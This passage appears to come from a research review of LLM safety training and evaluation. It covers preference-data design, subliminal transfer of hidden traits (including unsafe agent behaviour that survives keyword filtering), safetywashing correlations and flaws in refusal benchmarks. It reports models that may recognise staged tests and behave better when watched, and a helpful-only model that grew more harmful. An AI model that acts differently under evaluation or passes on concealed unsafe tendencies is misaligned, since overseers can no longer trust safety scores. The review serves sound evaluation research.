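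Labelling answers as preferred or rejected by their source, as SPIN does, seems to do much more damage. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could separate the two kinds of answer nearly perfectly. The model could therefore lower the loss by copying GPT-4o's style without learning what makes an answer safe. Matching the answers' average length, cleaning up their format or matching their relevance did not solve the problem, so it is still unclear which difference causes the harm.

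SpecAlign also takes its two answers from different models. Wang, Huang and colleagues reduced the risk by choosing a second model whose violating answers shared more wording with the compliant ones.

The choice of data hardly affected general ability. When Wang, Chen and colleagues applied the same recipes to ordinary prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's average over five general benchmarks stayed between 56% and 58%. With the safety prompts, the same model's attack success rate ranged from 16% to 64%, a difference that a developer choosing a recipe by its general scores would have missed.

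### Subliminal learning

Text can also pass on traits that no reader would notice in it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves cats, and the teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything other than numbers. They then fine-tune a copy of the original model on the remaining outputs, and the copy sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

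The usual explanation depends on the two models having the same starting weights. Suppose a model has two weights, both zero. Its output on number lists is the sum of the two weights, and its preference for cats is the first weight alone. Raising the first weight to 1 produces a teacher that prefers cats and changes the output on numbers from 0 to 1. A student that starts with both weights at zero and learns to match that output by gradient descent raises each weight to 0.5. It now has half the teacher's preference for cats, although it trained only on numbers. If the student's preference for cats were instead the first weight minus the second, the same training would leave it unchanged.

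More generally, let $\Delta$ be the small change in weights that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let $J$ contain the derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. On any text, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. With a squared-error loss, the student's first step is proportional to $J^\top J\Delta$, and

$$\Delta \cdot (J^\top J \Delta) = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

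so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. This holds only for small changes, and it doesn't guarantee that every trait will transfer.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. With the system prompt used in training, Qwen2.5-7B named wolves up to 50.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% before training, but with no system prompt it named them about 13% of the time. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M.

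Tang and colleagues also found that a shared starting point greatly helps transfer but isn't necessary. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control model, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points among them. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction.

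Most of these experiments involve harmless preferences, but the effect also extends to how agents act. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a student agent learned a teacher's preference for an unsafe action from records of safe behaviour, even after a keyword filter had removed explicit traces of it.

### What this means for self-training

If a model trains on data written by an identical copy of itself, $\Delta$ is zero and there is nothing to transfer. The risk arises when the teacher has changed since the starting point or has a different prompt. Suppose a developer trains a model with a flawed reward, uses it to write programs, keeps only those that pass their tests and fine-tunes the original model on them. Filtering out the programs that fail may not remove a tendency that the flawed reward created.

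Self-distillation may transfer a teacher's preferences more readily than ordinary SFT, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every token. Tang and colleagues found that learning from these probabilities transferred preferences more consistently and with less training, even though the student wrote all the text. Removing 43 tokens for animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer but didn't eliminate it.

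A model's own answers can be the better choice for safety training and still preserve or spread faults that a filter misses. Developers therefore have to test the trained model's behaviour as well as check the training text.

### Whether capability scores predict safety

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how far safety benchmarks track general ability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, including MATH, GSM8K and MMLU, into a single capability score. This is the first principal component, the weighted combination along which the models differ most, and it captured 70.8% of the variation. They then computed its rank correlation with each safety benchmark. In this table, a positive number means that more capable models scored as safer:

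| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation | 78.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62.1 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoiding social bias | −37.3 |
| TAP | Resisting jailbreaks that a model writes | −42.8 |
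| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. TruthfulQA and MT-Bench therefore behaved like two more capability tests, so a company could present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety. For the same reason, SPIN's 11-point gain on TruthfulQA is weak evidence that the model became more honest.

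These correlations compare different models, so they can't show what a round of training does to any one model. They may also change as developers improve their safety training. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and safety on misalignment tests for its first 21 models, but only −0.16 in the expanded set of 40. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks was +0.34, though it had been negative in 2024. Models from different companies differed in safety even when their capability scores were similar.

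Other studies also find a weak link between benchmark scores and safe behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and Chatbot Arena ratings. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separated honesty from accuracy by testing whether models lie under pressure, and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

Safety tests seem to measure something in common that capability scores miss. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) removed the part of each alignment score that was related to capability. A single common factor still explained 28.8% of the remaining variation, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance.

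### Instruction following as a part of safety

Some researchers would not separate instruction following from safety, because a powerful system that misunderstands its instructions could do serious damage. For example, an agent told to clear temporary files must understand that the user wants to keep the project. Deliberative alignment and SpecAlign strengthen this argument because both express safety policies as written instructions, which a model must be able to follow.

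Ren, Basart and colleagues present this case but are not persuaded by it. One of their counterarguments is that current benchmarks mostly measure success at commercially useful tasks, such as summarizing and writing code. If more capable models will understand people better anyway, a higher score is also not separate progress on safety.

Whether following instructions makes a model safer depends on whose instructions it follows. Bai and colleagues' helpful-only model became more harmful as its training continued, probably because it grew more willing to help with dangerous requests. IFEval can't measure this because it contains no case in which obeying the user would be wrong. A benchmark in which a user's request conflicts with the developer's rules is a better test of safety, and SpecAlign's compliance test comes closer to that. Instruction following is best seen as an ability that both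 safe behaviour and harmful compliance require.

### Losing refusals through harmless training

Training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported this in 2023, and He, Xia and Henderson later studied which harmless examples have this effect. A set of coding or mathematics answers normally contains no refusals, so SFT on it only trains the model to help. The model may then forget when to refuse, as it can forget other skills, and a higher coding score would not reveal this.

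*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) evaluated 32 models with 3 to 235 billion parameters and concluded that post-training and distillation may systematically degrade safety. But the three safest models were all reasoning models, so further training doesn't always have this effect.

A refusal test before and after training can detect a loss of safe behaviour, but its results can mislead. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues for measuring ability alongside safety. If fine-tuning damages a model so badly that it answers a request for bomb-making instructions with nonsense, a judge may record the answer as safe, even though the model is harmless only because it can no longer give useful answers.

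### What safety tests can miss

The choice of scoring method can reverse a result. Wang, Chen and colleagues also scored jailbreaks with a keyword method, which counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no standard refusal phrases. For a Mistral model trained on human-labelled pairs, the keyword method counted 90% of attacks as successful, while GPT-4o counted only 4%.

A score may also reflect the software around a model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores because filters blocked every prompt before it reached the models. The filters protect users of those services, but the scores don't show how the models would have answered. Other tests are too easy to show differences between models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, 11 of 22 models refused every request in one jailbreak test until the researchers added published jailbreak templates.

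The hardest problem is that a model may recognize a test and behave better than it would in real use, and the score would not show the difference. Kutasov and colleagues used models pretrained before Anthropic published its blackmail test, so the pretraining data could not have included descriptions of it. But a model may still recognize that a situation looks staged. Synthetic safety data may make this worse, because a model trained on thousands of invented dilemmas can also learn to recognize them.
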